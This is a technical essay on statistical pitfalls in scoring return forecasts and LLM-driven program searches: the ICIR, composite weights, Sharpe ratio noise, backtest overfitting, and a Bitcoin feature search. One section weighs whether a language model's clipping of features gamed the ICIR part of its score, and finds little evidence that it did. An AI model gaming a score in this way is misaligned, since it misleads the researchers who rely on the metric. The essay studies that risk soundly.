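Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the complex model's strategy performed well but disputes that the model learned anything from its training data. When a regression has far more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns it trained on, in this case 12 monthly returns. The weights depend on how closely each past month's variables resemble the current ones. With Kelly and colleagues' settings, the similarity of two months is approximately exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their variables. It is 0.82 when d² is 0.1 and 0.14 when d² is 1.

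Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the months most similar to the current one are usually the most recent. The forecast therefore gives most weight to recent returns, and trading on it means buying after the market has risen, which is a momentum strategy. When the variables fluctuate more, the months resemble one another less and the positions shrink. Nagel concludes that the 12,000 features amount to a momentum strategy with smaller positions in volatile times.

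Nagel tested this explanation by adding an artificial component to the returns so that they tended to reverse. A model that learned from its data should then have switched to trading on reversals. The complex model kept trading on momentum, and its returns were negative after adjustment for market exposure. In a second test, Nagel removed most of the predictive information from the 15 variables but preserved their persistence and changes in volatility. The strategy performed almost as well as before.

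Benign overfitting means that a model fits its training data perfectly and still predicts new data well. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that something similar can happen when there is nothing to predict. In a simplified case with uncorrelated features and no true signal, the model's extra squared error, as a share of the variance of returns, is 1/(P/T − 1), where P is the number of features and T the number of observations. The extra error is 100% with twice as many features as observations and falls to 0.1% with 1,000 times as many. R-squared improves as the model grows because the forecasts move toward the historical average.

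They also re-estimated the model of Kelly and colleagues on US data. The table shows annual Sharpe ratios, with no ridge penalty in the complex models:

| Strategy | 1931–2020 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Following the average return of the last 12 months | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Complex model with an intercept | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Complex model without an intercept, as in the original | 0.40 | 0.33 |
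| The same, with each feature's average subtracted | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The model with an intercept had an R-squared of −0.01 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.45 over the full period. Its returns had a correlation of 0.86 with those of the 12-month average strategy, to which it added nothing statistically significant. In a version that chose its penalty from past data, replacing the predictors with randomly chosen stretches of their own history left the Sharpe ratio at 0.43.

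The R-squared of −0.01 is relative to the 12-month average, which is itself a noisy forecast. If monthly returns were independent, a constant forecast of zero should score about 0.05 against the same benchmark. The complex model therefore probably forecast the size of returns less accurately than a constant zero would have, even though it came close to its benchmark.

Guo and colleagues say that leaving out the intercept forces the features to reproduce the average return, and that the performance disappears once each feature's average is subtracted. They report that Kelly and Malamud defended the omission in 2025 on the grounds that the average monthly return is only 0.007. Guo and colleagues reply that the model uses returns divided by their recent volatility, and that these average 0.16, which is statistically far from zero. Kelly and Malamud also objected that Nagel had constructed the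 volatility-adjusted momentum strategy after seeing the results. That objection does not apply to the 12-month average, because it is a standard benchmark.

The critics have the stronger case on whether this model learned from its 12-month training windows. Nagel's artificial returns are the best evidence, because they separate learning from a built-in tendency that happened to be profitable. The historical average explains less of the original model's performance. Without an intercept, the model's returns had a correlation of only 0.38 with those of the historical-average strategy, and the performance left unexplained fell just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Neither reply shows that large models cannot predict returns when they have more data.

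The dispute suggests that both kinds of score could mislead a feature search. Discarding every candidate with a negative R-squared could remove useful features whose forecasts are too large or too uncertain in size. A positive Sharpe ratio could come from behavior that the model would have shown with any data.

### Large moves and squared errors

Because R-squared uses squared errors, a few extreme returns can affect it greatly. A 3% move in Bitcoin within ten minutes is about 14 times the standard deviation implied by the 2024 figures, so it adds about 200 times as much to the sum of squared returns as an average period does.

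Suppose the price falls by 3% in one minute. That fall appears in ten overlapping ten-minute returns. If a forecaster happens to predict −0.1% before each of them, those ten forecasts reduce the squared error by about 12% of the old forecaster's total reduction for the year. Forecasts of +0.1% would increase it by about as much. A search often compares candidates whose scores differ by less than that, so a single crash could determine which candidate the search keeps.

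Limiting extreme inputs helps somewhat. MadEvolve's winning program caps every feature at five standard deviations, which limits how large its forecasts can get after a sharp market move, but the score still uses uncapped returns.

Removing the largest returns would discard moves that can account for much of a trader's profit or loss. Using absolute errors instead of squared ones would reduce the influence of these moves, but it would reward forecasts of the median return. Average profit depends on the mean, which can differ from the median when large gains and losses are not equally common. A researcher can keep R-squared and recalculate it without the few most influential days to see whether the same candidate still scores highest.

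## Stability ratios and weighted composite scores

A good average can come from steady prediction or from a few exceptional weeks. Researchers usually measure steadiness with the ICIR, the mean of the periodic ICs divided by their standard deviation:

ICIR = mean IC / standard deviation of IC

In the Bitcoin experiment, each period is a day. The evolved forecaster's daily rank ICs averaged 0.110 in 2024 with an ICIR of 1.56, so their standard deviation was about 0.07. The ICIR had a weight of 0.3 in the score that guided the feature search, but it contributed almost three-quarters of the winning score.

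### From a ratio to a t-statistic

The average of n independent ICs has a standard error equal to their standard deviation divided by √n. Dividing the mean IC by this standard error gives

t = ICIR × √n

By convention, a t-statistic above about 2 is evidence that the true mean is not zero. An ICIR of 0.5 over 36 months gives a t-statistic of 3. Over the 366 days of 2024, the old Bitcoin forecaster's ICIR of 1.03 gives 19.7, and the evolved forecaster's 1.56 gives 29.8. Both are so far above 2 that the difference between them adds little to the evidence that the correlation was real.

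Evidence that a model has some predictive power also doesn't show that it has a lot. *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models* (2020) points out that a model with a true IC of 0.01 can contain weak information that is hard to detect, and that a measured IC of 0.01 may reflect no information. If the ICs have a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.01 needs 400 independent periods to reach a t-statistic of 2.

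The periods are often not independent. Suppose a model forecasts returns over the next 20 trading days, and a researcher calculates an IC every day. Neighbouring ICs then share 19 of their 20 days of returns. If the forecasts change slowly, 250 daily ICs contain about as much information as 12.5 independent ones. An ICIR of 0.3 then gives a t-statistic of about 1.1, not the 4.7 the researcher would get by treating all 250 ICs as independent.

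ICs can also be dependent without overlap, because a signal may work for months and then stop working. If the correlation between neighbouring ICs is φ and fades geometrically as they get further apart, n periods are equivalent to about n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. When φ is 0.5, that is a third of the periods, and the t-statistic falls by 42%.

For ten-minute Bitcoin forecasts, nearly all the overlap between returns is within a day, so it hardly affects a t-statistic calculated from daily ICs. It does increase the standard deviation of those ICs. *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (Zhang, Wang and Cao, 2021) uses a formula by Ding and Martin that separates real changes in the IC from sampling noise, which has a variance of about 1/N for N stocks. A day of Bitcoin trading has 1,440 minutes, but the ten-minute returns overlap, so the variance of the noise is larger than 1/1,440. If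 one-minute returns are independent and the forecasts lose half their strength in five minutes, noise alone gives the daily ICs a standard deviation of about 0.068.

The actual figures for 2024 were 0.0715 for the old forecaster and 0.0705 for the new one. Nearly all of the day-to-day variation could therefore be sampling noise, in which case we can learn little from the ICIR about whether either forecaster's skill was stable.

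### When the steadier signal is worth more

Consider two signals:

| | Mean IC | Standard deviation | ICIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady signal | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Strong signal | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.6 |

The steady signal has the higher ICIR, although its average IC is half as large. This ranking is right for an investor who can freely change the size of every position. Qian and Hua showed that if a portfolio takes the same planned risk in each period and its profit is proportional to the IC, its information ratio is the mean IC divided by the IC's standard deviation. The investor can make every position in the steady signal 3.3 times as large, which raises the average gain to 0.10 in IC units, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The strong signal has an average gain of 0.06 at the same risk.

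An investor who is already at a position limit can't do this, and earns twice as much on average with the strong signal. Trading costs also favour the strong signal. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, costs reduce the mean IC but don't change its standard deviation. In the most expensive case they simulated, with a 1% trading cost and a correlation of 0.6 between consecutive forecasts, the reduction was about 0.015. Subtracting that from both mean ICs leaves the strong signal with a ratio of 0.45 and the other with 0.49. The strong signal has the higher ratio if the reduction exceeds 0.017.

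Short samples can also put the two in the wrong order. The standard error of an ICIR is roughly

√((1 + ICIR²/2) / n)

With 12 monthly ICs, the standard error of the ICIR is 0.35 for the steady signal and 0.31 for the strong one. If the two signals' estimation errors are independent, the strong signal has the higher measured ICIR about a fifth of the time.

### Better days that lower the ratio

A search can raise the ICIR by reducing the standard deviation of the IC, even if the mean falls too. Suppose a forecaster's daily IC alternates between 0.02 and 0.10. The mean is 0.06, the standard deviation is 0.04 and the ICIR is 1.5. A new version adds random noise to the forecasts on the good days, lowering their IC to 0.03. The mean falls to 0.025, but the standard deviation falls to 0.005, so the ICIR rises to 5. Sampling noise would prevent such a small standard deviation in the Bitcoin data,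 but the ICIR would still give the search an incentive to make good days worse.

In general, a small improvement on one day lowers the ICIR if that day's IC is already above

mean + (standard deviation)² / mean

For the evolved Bitcoin forecaster, this threshold is 0.155. If its daily ICs are normally distributed, about 26% of days are above it. The search's full score also increases directly with the mean IC, which raises the threshold to about 0.171. Better ranking on the fifth of days with the highest ICs would still have lowered the score, apart from a small effect through R-squared.

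The Sharpe ratio has the same weakness. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagined an analyst who always knows which companies in an industry will do better than others. Buying the better half and selling the worse half short would have earned about 64% a year in a typical industry between 1981 and 1999, with a profit every year. Yet a fund that divided its money equally among such analysts would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because its gains varied from year to year. Cutting every gain to the size of the smallest would have removed that variation and made the ratio infinite.

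Real managers can give up their largest gains by selling options. They collect regular premiums and in return accept rare but very large losses. If no crash occurs in the measured period, the record looks excellent. Goetzmann and colleagues describe a hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry and appears to have relied partly on this method. The Art Institute of Chicago, an investor in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

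*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), by the same four economists, finds that gaming can substantially affect popular measures even when transaction costs are high. It also describes a measure that managers cannot manipulate, which resembles the average of a power utility function over the history of returns. Such a function always rises with the return, but a loss lowers it by more than an equal gain raises it. The measure therefore penalises bad periods without penalising good ones. A search could do something similar by averaging an increasing function of the daily ICs that flattens at high values.

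The comparison with fund managers is imperfect because a search has no intention to deceive, although selection can favour the same behaviour. Daily ICs also lie between −1 and 1, so no single day can damage the average as a crash damages a fund. Trading losses can still be much larger than the ICIR suggests. With the default constants, the evolved Bitcoin forecaster's largest loss from a peak was $7,391 in 2024, slightly less than the old one's. In the test period, the evolved forecaster still had an ICIR of 1.35, but its largest loss from a peak was $49,053, compared with $8,200 for the old one. Unsuitable constants probably explain part of that loss.

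Kvasiuk and colleagues rejected the Sharpe ratio as a score for trading code because a candidate can raise it by trading only on its most confident forecasts. In a feature search, a candidate cannot skip minutes this way because the daily IC includes all of them.

However, the ICIR can be higher for forecasts that change faster. Under the same assumptions as before, sampling noise gives the daily ICs a standard deviation of 0.026 if the forecasts are unrelated from one minute to the next, and up to 0.083 if they change slowly. With a mean IC of 0.05, the ICIR would be about 1.9 for the unrelated forecasts and 0.6 for the slow ones. The ICIR can therefore favour forecasts that require frequent, expensive trades.

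### Clipping at five standard deviations

The winning program clips (caps) every feature at five standard deviations to "stabilize ICIR", according to a comment in its code. Kvasiuk and colleagues explain that clipping keeps extreme events from inflating the standard deviation of the daily ICs. They conclude that the language model had identified the ICIR as the decisive part of the score.

This sounds like exploitation, but the results don't show any:

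| | Old, 2024 | New, 2024 | Old, 2025 test | New, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean daily rank IC | 0.0736 | 0.1100 | 0.0592 | 0.0989 |
| ICIR | 1.03 | 1.56 | 0.99 | 1.35 |
| Implied standard deviation | 0.0715 | 0.0705 | 0.0598 | 0.0733 |

The ICIR rose because the mean IC rose. The standard deviation hardly changed in 2024 and was higher for the new forecaster in the test period.

The extreme-events explanation is also doubtful, because ranks already limit the effect of any single extreme forecast. Clipping probably matters more when the system fits the ridge regression, because a few extreme feature values can strongly influence the coefficients. Limiting that influence is common statistical practice and can improve prediction.

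The best evidence that clipping is not just a trick to raise ICIR comes from the search that evolved the features and the trading code together. That search scored programs on profit, without ICIR, and the winning program still clipped its new features, for example by keeping volatility ratios between 0.2 and 5. Clipping can therefore survive a search that has no ICIR term, although language models may simply add it out of habit.

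Clipping therefore looks like sound practice with a questionable justification. Kvasiuk and colleagues do not report a test of this, but a researcher could remove the clipping from the winning program, refit the regression and compare the mean IC and ICIR. If the mean IC stayed the same or fell without clipping, then clipping would be harmless or useful. If the mean IC rose while the ICIR fell, clipping would have improved the score by reducing predictive power.

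The paper describes the clipping as global, which could cause trouble in live trading. If the program calculates the standard deviation from a whole year of data, the limit it applies in January depends on prices from later months. The effect is probably small, but a live system would have to set its limits from past data.

### What the composite rewarded

The full score for the feature search was

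0.4 × R-squared + 0.3 × IC + 0.3 × ICIR/5

The three parts contributed very different amounts:

| | Nominal weight | Old forecaster | New forecaster | Share of new score | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.4 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 1% | 2% |
| Rank IC | 0.3 | 0.0221 | 0.0330 | 26% | 25% |
| ICIR/5 | 0.3 | 0.0618 | 0.0936 | 73% | 73% |

R-squared had the largest nominal weight but almost no influence on the score. Doubling it again, from 0.0043 to 0.0086, would have raised the score by as much as increasing the ICIR from 1.56 to 1.59.

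Selection depends only on differences between candidates, so a component's share of the gain matters more than its share of the total. Adding 10 to every candidate's R-squared, for example, would make that component dominate the total without changing the order of any two candidates.

Although the ICIR dominated the score, the search did not necessarily reward stability. The ICIR was about 14 times the mean IC for both the old and the new forecaster, because the standard deviations of their daily ICs were almost the same. At that ratio, the score is roughly 1.15 times the mean IC plus a tiny R-squared term, so the search may have been close to one that used rank IC alone. The ICIR would have made a separate difference only among candidates whose daily ICs varied by different amounts. For example, the steady and strong signals above would score 0.069 and 0.054, leaving out R-squared.

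Kvasiuk and colleagues tried to balance the components so that no single measure would dominate in extreme cases. They limited R-squared and IC to between −1 and 1, and the ICIR to between −5 and 5, then divided the ICIR by five so that all three had the same permitted range. But equal ranges did not give the measures equal influence, because the winning R-squared was only 0.4% of its permitted maximum, while the IC reached 11% and the ICIR 31%.

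Organisations that publish rankings have the same problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe a dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. If the scores are uncorrelated and the variance for publications is seven times that of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the average and the other two for 11% each. Paruolo and colleagues also examined six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that a component's stated weight hardly ever matched its actual influence.

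They also discuss an older measure, the effective weight, which is the covariance between a component's weighted value and the total score, divided by the variance of the total. With only two candidates, it equals the share of the gain in the table above. Calculating it for the whole search would require the component values of all 775 programs.

### FactorEngine's factor of ten

Some searches adjust for the difference in size directly. FactorEngine, a system in which language models write programs that rank Chinese stocks, uses this score:

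¼ × (10 × IC + ICIR + 10 × rank IC + rank ICIR)

Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026) say in *FactorEngine* that the score balances linear and rank-based measures of strength and stability. In one of their published tests, on 300 large Chinese companies, the IC was 0.032, the rank IC 0.034 and the two ICIRs 0.22 and 0.24. With these values, multiplying the two ICs by ten raises their combined share of the score from 13% to 59%. The figures come from a model that combines many signals, whereas the search scores one signal at a time, so its shares may differ.

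The right multiplier depends on the data. In the Chinese results the ICIR is about seven times the IC, so multiplying the IC by ten gives it slightly more influence than the ICIR. In the Bitcoin experiment the ICIR is 14 times the IC, so the same multiplier would leave the ICIR with more influence. FactorEngine's score has no R-squared. Leaving it out suits a trading strategy that buys the 50 top-ranked stocks and does not use the size of the forecasts.

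The four components largely repeat one another. *AlphaSAGE* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports both IC and ICIR for nine ways of finding stock signals. On the same Chinese index, all nine methods rank in the same order on both measures, and that order has a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the Sharpe ratio. On the S&P 500, the rank correlation with the Sharpe ratio is 0.60 for IC and 0.62 for ICIR. In these tests, adding ICIR to a score that already contains IC would therefore have given almost no extra guidance about performance.

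### Standardising the components or keeping them apart

The usual way to remove differences in spread is to standardise each component by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation across candidates. This does not remove the effect of correlation. If the dean standardises all three scores, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, those two each have a squared correlation of 0.66 with the average of the three, compared with 0.23 for publications. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) makes the same point about implicit weights. In the Bitcoin score, if the IC and ICIR moved together perfectly and R-squared varied independently, standardising would give R-squared 31% of the variance instead of its nominal 40%. Paruolo and colleagues found that, because of correlations, often no set of positive weights can achieve the stated importance.

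If the averages and standard deviations used for scaling come from the current population, a program's score changes whenever other programs enter or leave. Two programs can even swap ranks although neither has changed. A researcher can avoid this by fixing these values before the search, for example by computing them from a trial run.

Balancing the components better could also have made the Bitcoin search worse. If the score had divided each component by the old forecaster's value before applying the same weights, R-squared would have supplied 58% of the winning program's gain. But the rise in R-squared probably came mostly or entirely from larger forecasts, which a simple rescaling could have produced. This had little effect on the original search only because R-squared had so little influence on the score. A researcher therefore needs to know what can raise a component before choosing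 its weight.

The alternative is to keep the measures separate. In a multi-objective search, a candidate stays in the population unless another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The evolved Bitcoin forecaster beats the old one on all three measures, so any positive weights would rank it first. The steady signal has the higher ICIR and the strong signal has the higher mean IC, so both would stay in the population. The researcher can then consider the position limits and trading costs when choosing between them.

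This approach keeps more candidates as the number of measures grows, including some that survive because of a lucky result on one measure. Using both IC and ICIR would make this worse without adding much information. A simpler method is to maximise one measure and set limits on the others. For example, the search could select the candidate with the highest mean IC among those whose daily ICs have a standard deviation below 0.08. Smoother results would not improve a candidate's ranking once it met that limit.

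## Sampling noise and repeated selection

Every score is an estimate from a limited stretch of data, so a forecaster can score well by luck. Luck matters more when the score is noisier or the search compares more candidates.

### Telling two forecasters apart

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived how far a measured Sharpe ratio is likely to be from its true value. If returns are independent and normally distributed, a ratio S measured over n periods has a standard error of

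√((1 + S²/2) / n)

Here S is the ratio per period, so an annual figure has to be converted to a per-period one. With the default constants, the old Bitcoin forecaster had an annual ratio of 3.82 over the 283 test days. Bitcoin trades every day, so the daily ratio is 3.82/√365, or 0.20. The formula gives a daily standard error of 0.060, or 1.15 in annual terms. The new forecaster's annual ratio of 2.47 has a standard error of 1.14.

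If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.15² + 1.14²), or about 1.62. The gap of 1.35 is smaller than that. The same method works for dollar profits and for the mean IC:

| New minus old, 2025 test | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio, default constants | −1.35 | 1.62 | −0.8 |
| Profit, default constants | −$18,949 | $18,900 | −1.0 |
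| Sharpe ratio, retuned constants | 0.00 | 1.62 | 0.0 |
| Profit, retuned constants | $56,878 | $52,100 | 1.1 |
| Mean daily rank IC | 0.040 | 0.0056 | 7.1 |

On this estimate, the new forecaster's lower profit with the old constants and its higher profit after retuning are both differences of less than the conventional two standard errors, so both could be noise. With the default constants, Claude Code's forecaster trailed the old one by much more, $73,982, but Kvasiuk and colleagues give no Sharpe ratio for that result, so the same calculation is impossible. After retuning, its Sharpe ratio was 1.12 higher than the old forecaster's, or 0.7 standard errors.

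The rank IC separates the forecasters easily. At this rate, a gap of two standard errors would take about 23 days of data, compared with about four and a half years for the Sharpe ratios with default constants. The IC is more precise because it uses all 1,440 forecasts in a day. Profit depends on a position that carries over from minute to minute, so a few large price moves can dominate it. Fees also lower the average profit without reducing the noise.

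Someone who wants to know present profit still needs the noisier figure, however.

### Shared days and losing streaks

These estimates treat the two forecasters' errors as independent, although both systems traded on the same days. If their daily profits had a correlation of 0.5, much of the noise would cancel out in the comparison, and the standard error of the difference in Sharpe ratios would fall from 1.62 to about 1.15. The gap of 1.35 would then be 1.2 standard errors, and it would reach two only with a correlation of about 0.83. A correlation of 0.5 between the daily ICs would raise the IC gap from seven standard errors to about ten.

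Daily results may also depend on one another. Lo found that serial correlation in monthly returns can inflate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by up to 65%, and that correcting for it can change fund rankings dramatically.

The Bitcoin results suggest such dependence. If the reported Sharpe ratio comes from daily profits, the new forecaster's profits with the default constants had a standard deviation of about $760 a day. If the days were independent, the standard deviation of total profit over 283 days would be about $12,800. The largest loss from a peak was $49,053, almost four times as much. Even if the system's true average profit was zero, independent days would produce a loss this large less than once in a thousand test periods. Losing days probably came in runs, so the true standard error is probably larger than 1.14.

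Extreme returns matter too. López de Prado (2017) gives a version of the formula, due to Mertens, that does not assume normal returns:

√((1 + S²/2 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 3)S²/4) / n)

The skewness γ₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis γ₄ is above 3 when extreme days are more common than in a normal distribution. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 20, the old forecaster's standard error would rise from 1.15 to 1.43. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to markets where volatile days cluster together.

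A researcher with the daily profits of both systems can compute a confidence interval for the difference in their Sharpe ratios. Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, recommend drawing blocks of consecutive days at random, with replacement, to build an artificial history. Each draw takes both systems' returns for the same days, which preserves the correlation between them, and the blocks preserve much of the dependence over time. Repeating this many times gives the interval. If it includes zero, the data do not show which system has the higher Sharpe ratio.

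### The best of many noisy scores

A search that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick one with favourable noise. Suppose N candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors. The highest score then exceeds the true value by at most

√(2 ln N)

standard errors on average. For the 775 candidates in the feature search, this ceiling is 3.65. (The exact average is about 3.2.) The mean IC on the 2024 data has a standard error of about 0.0037, so luck could add up to 0.014. The observed gain was 0.036, more than two and a half times the ceiling.

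The ceiling is probably too high for this search. Most candidates are altered versions of earlier ones, so they share much of their noise. This shared noise moves their scores up or down together and doesn't affect which one is selected. The test data also suggest that luck contributed little to the gain. If 0.014 of it had been luck, the gain should have shrunk to about 0.022 in 2025, but it was 0.040.

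Noise would have been a bigger problem if the search had scored candidates by Sharpe ratio. With one year of data, the ratio's standard error is about 1, so the luckiest of 775 equally good candidates could score up to 3.7 too high by chance. With the default constants, the new forecaster's 2024 ratio was 2.8 higher than the old one's. This gain is evidence for the new forecaster because the search did not select it by Sharpe ratio. If the search had picked the highest of 775 ratios, luck alone could have produced a gain that large.

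The ceiling rises slowly with the number of candidates:

| Independent candidates | Ceiling in standard errors | Years of data that lower the ceiling to an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 775 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| 93,000 | 4.8 | 22.9 |

The last row is for a hypothetical version of the feature search that retunes the constants 120 times for each of the 775 candidates. The table suggests that Kvasiuk and colleagues were right to fear that such tuning would fit noise, but that the effect is limited, since 120 times as many trials raise the ceiling by less than a third.

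Noise also makes the search choose worse candidates. In *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey automated searches for trading signals. They describe each observed score as true merit plus estimation noise, and regard unreliable scores as the field's main bottleneck because a more powerful generator of candidates also finds overfitted patterns faster.

When measured profit is noisy, selecting on a proxy can find a better candidate. Suppose the candidates' true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best of 775 measured ratios will be about 3.6 above average, but that candidate's true ratio will be only 0.7 above average. Selecting on a proxy that has almost no noise and a correlation of 0.7 with the true ratio gives a candidate whose true ratio is 1.1 above average. In this example,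 any such proxy selects better than the measured ratio if its correlation with the true ratio exceeds 0.45, which is the measured ratio's own correlation.

The example depends on how much noise the candidates share. If their daily profits have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the noise that distinguishes them has a standard deviation of only about 0.3. The correlation between measured and true ratios is then about 0.85, which few proxies could match. Noise is therefore a weaker argument against using profit when a search makes small changes to similar programs, provided those changes still produce real differences in merit. A researcher can check how much noise the candidates share by correlating the daily profits of a sample of them.

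### Backtest overfitting and the deflated Sharpe ratio

Finance researchers call this problem backtest overfitting, where a backtest is a simulation of a strategy on past data. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) proved that trying fairly few versions of a strategy is enough to produce an impressive backtest. For example, the best of ten worthless strategies averages a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 on one year of data. They also note that analysts rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors cannot tell how much of a result is luck.

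The deflated Sharpe ratio is one remedy. According to the encyclopedia article *Deflated Sharpe ratio*, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado developed it in 2014 to correct for selection, short samples and returns that are not normally distributed. The researcher first uses the spread of Sharpe ratios across trials to estimate the highest ratio that number of trials would produce without any skill. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then the probability, under the usual approximations, that the chosen strategy's true ratio is above that threshold.

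The search that evolved the features and trading code together tried 743 programs, and the winner had a Sharpe ratio of 8.85 in 2024. If the spread of Sharpe ratios across unskilled trials is 1, the threshold for the best of 743 is about 3.2, and the winner is more than five standard errors above it. However, the original system already had a ratio of 4.81, so passing this threshold is little evidence that the search improved the system.

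Paulsen and Söhl (2017), in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, point out another limit. Corrections based on the number of trials remove the part of a score that comes from fitting noise. They do not account for estimation error, meaning that the chosen settings differ from the truly best ones and so earn less on new data. For a strategy with k adjustable parameters and T years of data, Paulsen and Söhl correct the best Sharpe ratio S for both effects:

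expected ratio on new data = S − k/(T·S)

With five parameters, ten years of data and a measured ratio of 1, the expected ratio is 0.5. The formula assumes that the parameters affect returns linearly, but it also holds approximately in some nonlinear cases when T is large.

No such formula can fully replace new data. In *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026) prove that the statistics of selected results alone are not enough to determine what share of the discoveries is false. They criticize a group of studies that used only published results to conclude that most published predictors of returns are genuine.

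### How much performance survives on new data

A common rule of thumb is to expect a strategy to keep half its backtested Sharpe ratio on new data. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, calculated the share kept by strategies that forecast returns with a linear regression. In a simulation based on commodity futures, a strategy backtested on ten years of data kept only about 30%. The share rises with more data and a stronger true signal, and falls with more assets and more signals per asset.

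In their explanation, a regression's coefficients contain errors that partly match the random returns in its training data, even when the researcher does not choose between strategies. These errors add profit on average when the researcher tests the strategy on the same data. On new data, they add risk but no profit on average.

The Bitcoin experiment avoids the first of these effects, because the search scored the regression on later data than it had learned from. With the evolved features, R-squared was about 0.0016 on the training data and 0.0043 in 2024, the opposite of what overfitted coefficients would produce. What remains is selection on the 2024 data and any change in the market. The original system helps to separate the two, because the search did not select it:

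| System | Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Sharpe ratio, 2025 test | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 4.81 | 3.82 | 79% |
| Old forecaster, retuned constants | 8.56 | 4.15 | 48% |
| New forecaster, default constants | 7.65 | 2.47 | 32% |
| New forecaster, retuned constants | 9.35 | 4.15 | 44% |
| Evolved position sizing | 4.83 | 4.45 | 92% |
| Evolved order placement | 6.49 | 5.12 | 79% |
| Features and trading code evolved together | 8.85 | 5.65 | 64% |

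The shares have standard errors of roughly 15 to 30 percentage points, so the order of the rows is uncertain. Searching 990 versions of the position-sizing code or 997 versions of the order-placement code did not noticeably reduce the share kept, while 120 trials of retuning appear to have reduced it a lot. For the old forecaster, retuning raised the Sharpe ratio by 3.75 in 2024 but by only 0.33 on the test data. With eight parameters and one year of data, Paulsen and Söhl's formula predicts a fall from 8.56 to about 7.6. That correction and ordinary noise do not easily explain the actual fall to 4.15. The market may have changed, or the constants may have fitted a few unusual days in 2024, which is plausible for a system that waits for sudden price drops.

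The new forecaster with the default constants had the lowest share. Nobody had selected that combination by its profit, so such selection cannot explain the fall. The mean IC fell less, keeping 80% of its value with the old forecaster and 90% with the new one.

Test data lose some of their value each time they influence a decision. Kvasiuk and colleagues limited each trading program to about 15 to 20 adjustable parameters because programs in early pilot runs had fitted the 2024 data closely but failed on later data. The limit is sensible, but if the pilot runs used the 2025 test data, they had already influenced the design of the final searches.

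### The chance test for the joint search

Kvasiuk and colleagues tested whether luck could explain how the joint search raised 2024 profit from $82,615 to $1.85 million. They considered a procedure that draws each candidate's profit at random from a normal distribution centred on the original system's profit, then reports the highest. This is a better comparison than one with worthless strategies because it tests whether the search improved on the original system.

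They set the standard deviation of the random profits at $17,200, which is the original system's profit divided by its Sharpe ratio. The winning program's profit is 103 standard deviations above the original's in 2024 and 45 above it on the test data, where the standard deviation is $15,100. Luck would account for at most about 3.4 standard deviations with the 335 trials they assumed, or 3.6 with all 743 programs. They conclude that chance could not have produced the result.

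The standard deviation in this test comes from a system that traded $502 million in 2024. The winning program traded 14.6 times as much, and larger trades increase both profit and noise. Dividing the winner's profit by its Sharpe ratio gives a standard deviation of about $210,000, 12 times the figure in the test. Making every trade of the original system 14.6 times as large would have raised its profit far above the supposed ceiling without improving the strategy.

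Kvasiuk and colleagues provide a formula for that case elsewhere in the paper. Profit before impact costs grows in proportion to trade size, and impact costs grow with its power of 1.5. By this formula, the enlarged original system would have earned about $545,000 in 2024 and $380,000 in the test period. The comparison then looks very different:

| Gain of the joint search, in standard deviations | 2024 | 2025 test |
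|---|---|---|
| Profit, with noise at the original trade size | 103 | 45 |
| Profit, against the enlarged original system | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Sharpe ratio, against the original system | 4.0 | 1.6 |

In 2024 the gain is still slightly above the ceiling of 3.6, which is higher than it should be because the candidates were not independent. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a far more plausible one than 103 standard deviations would imply.

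The test data were not used to select among the 743 programs, so the ordinary comparison of two Sharpe ratios applies to them. The winner's test Sharpe ratio was 5.65, and the original system's was 3.82. Allowing for noise in both, the gap is about 1.1 standard errors, or somewhat more if their daily profits are positively correlated. This is encouraging but far from conclusive. All four searches scored by profit improved the test Sharpe ratio, but they share the same days and the same starting system. If that system was unlucky in 2025, all four would look better than they are.

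Kvasiuk and colleagues also point to the rise in test profit during the search. At each stage they recorded the test profit of the program that was then best on the 2024 data. It rose from about $47,000 to $724,000, apart from a brief period of losses, whereas pure overfitting should have left it flat. Trade size weakens this argument as well, because the original system with larger trades would have earned about half of the final profit.

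### Luck and Goodhart's law

The winner of a search can disappoint because it was lucky or because it exploited a flaw in the score, and different checks reveal these two causes. People often apply Goodhart's law to both cases. The law is usually stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

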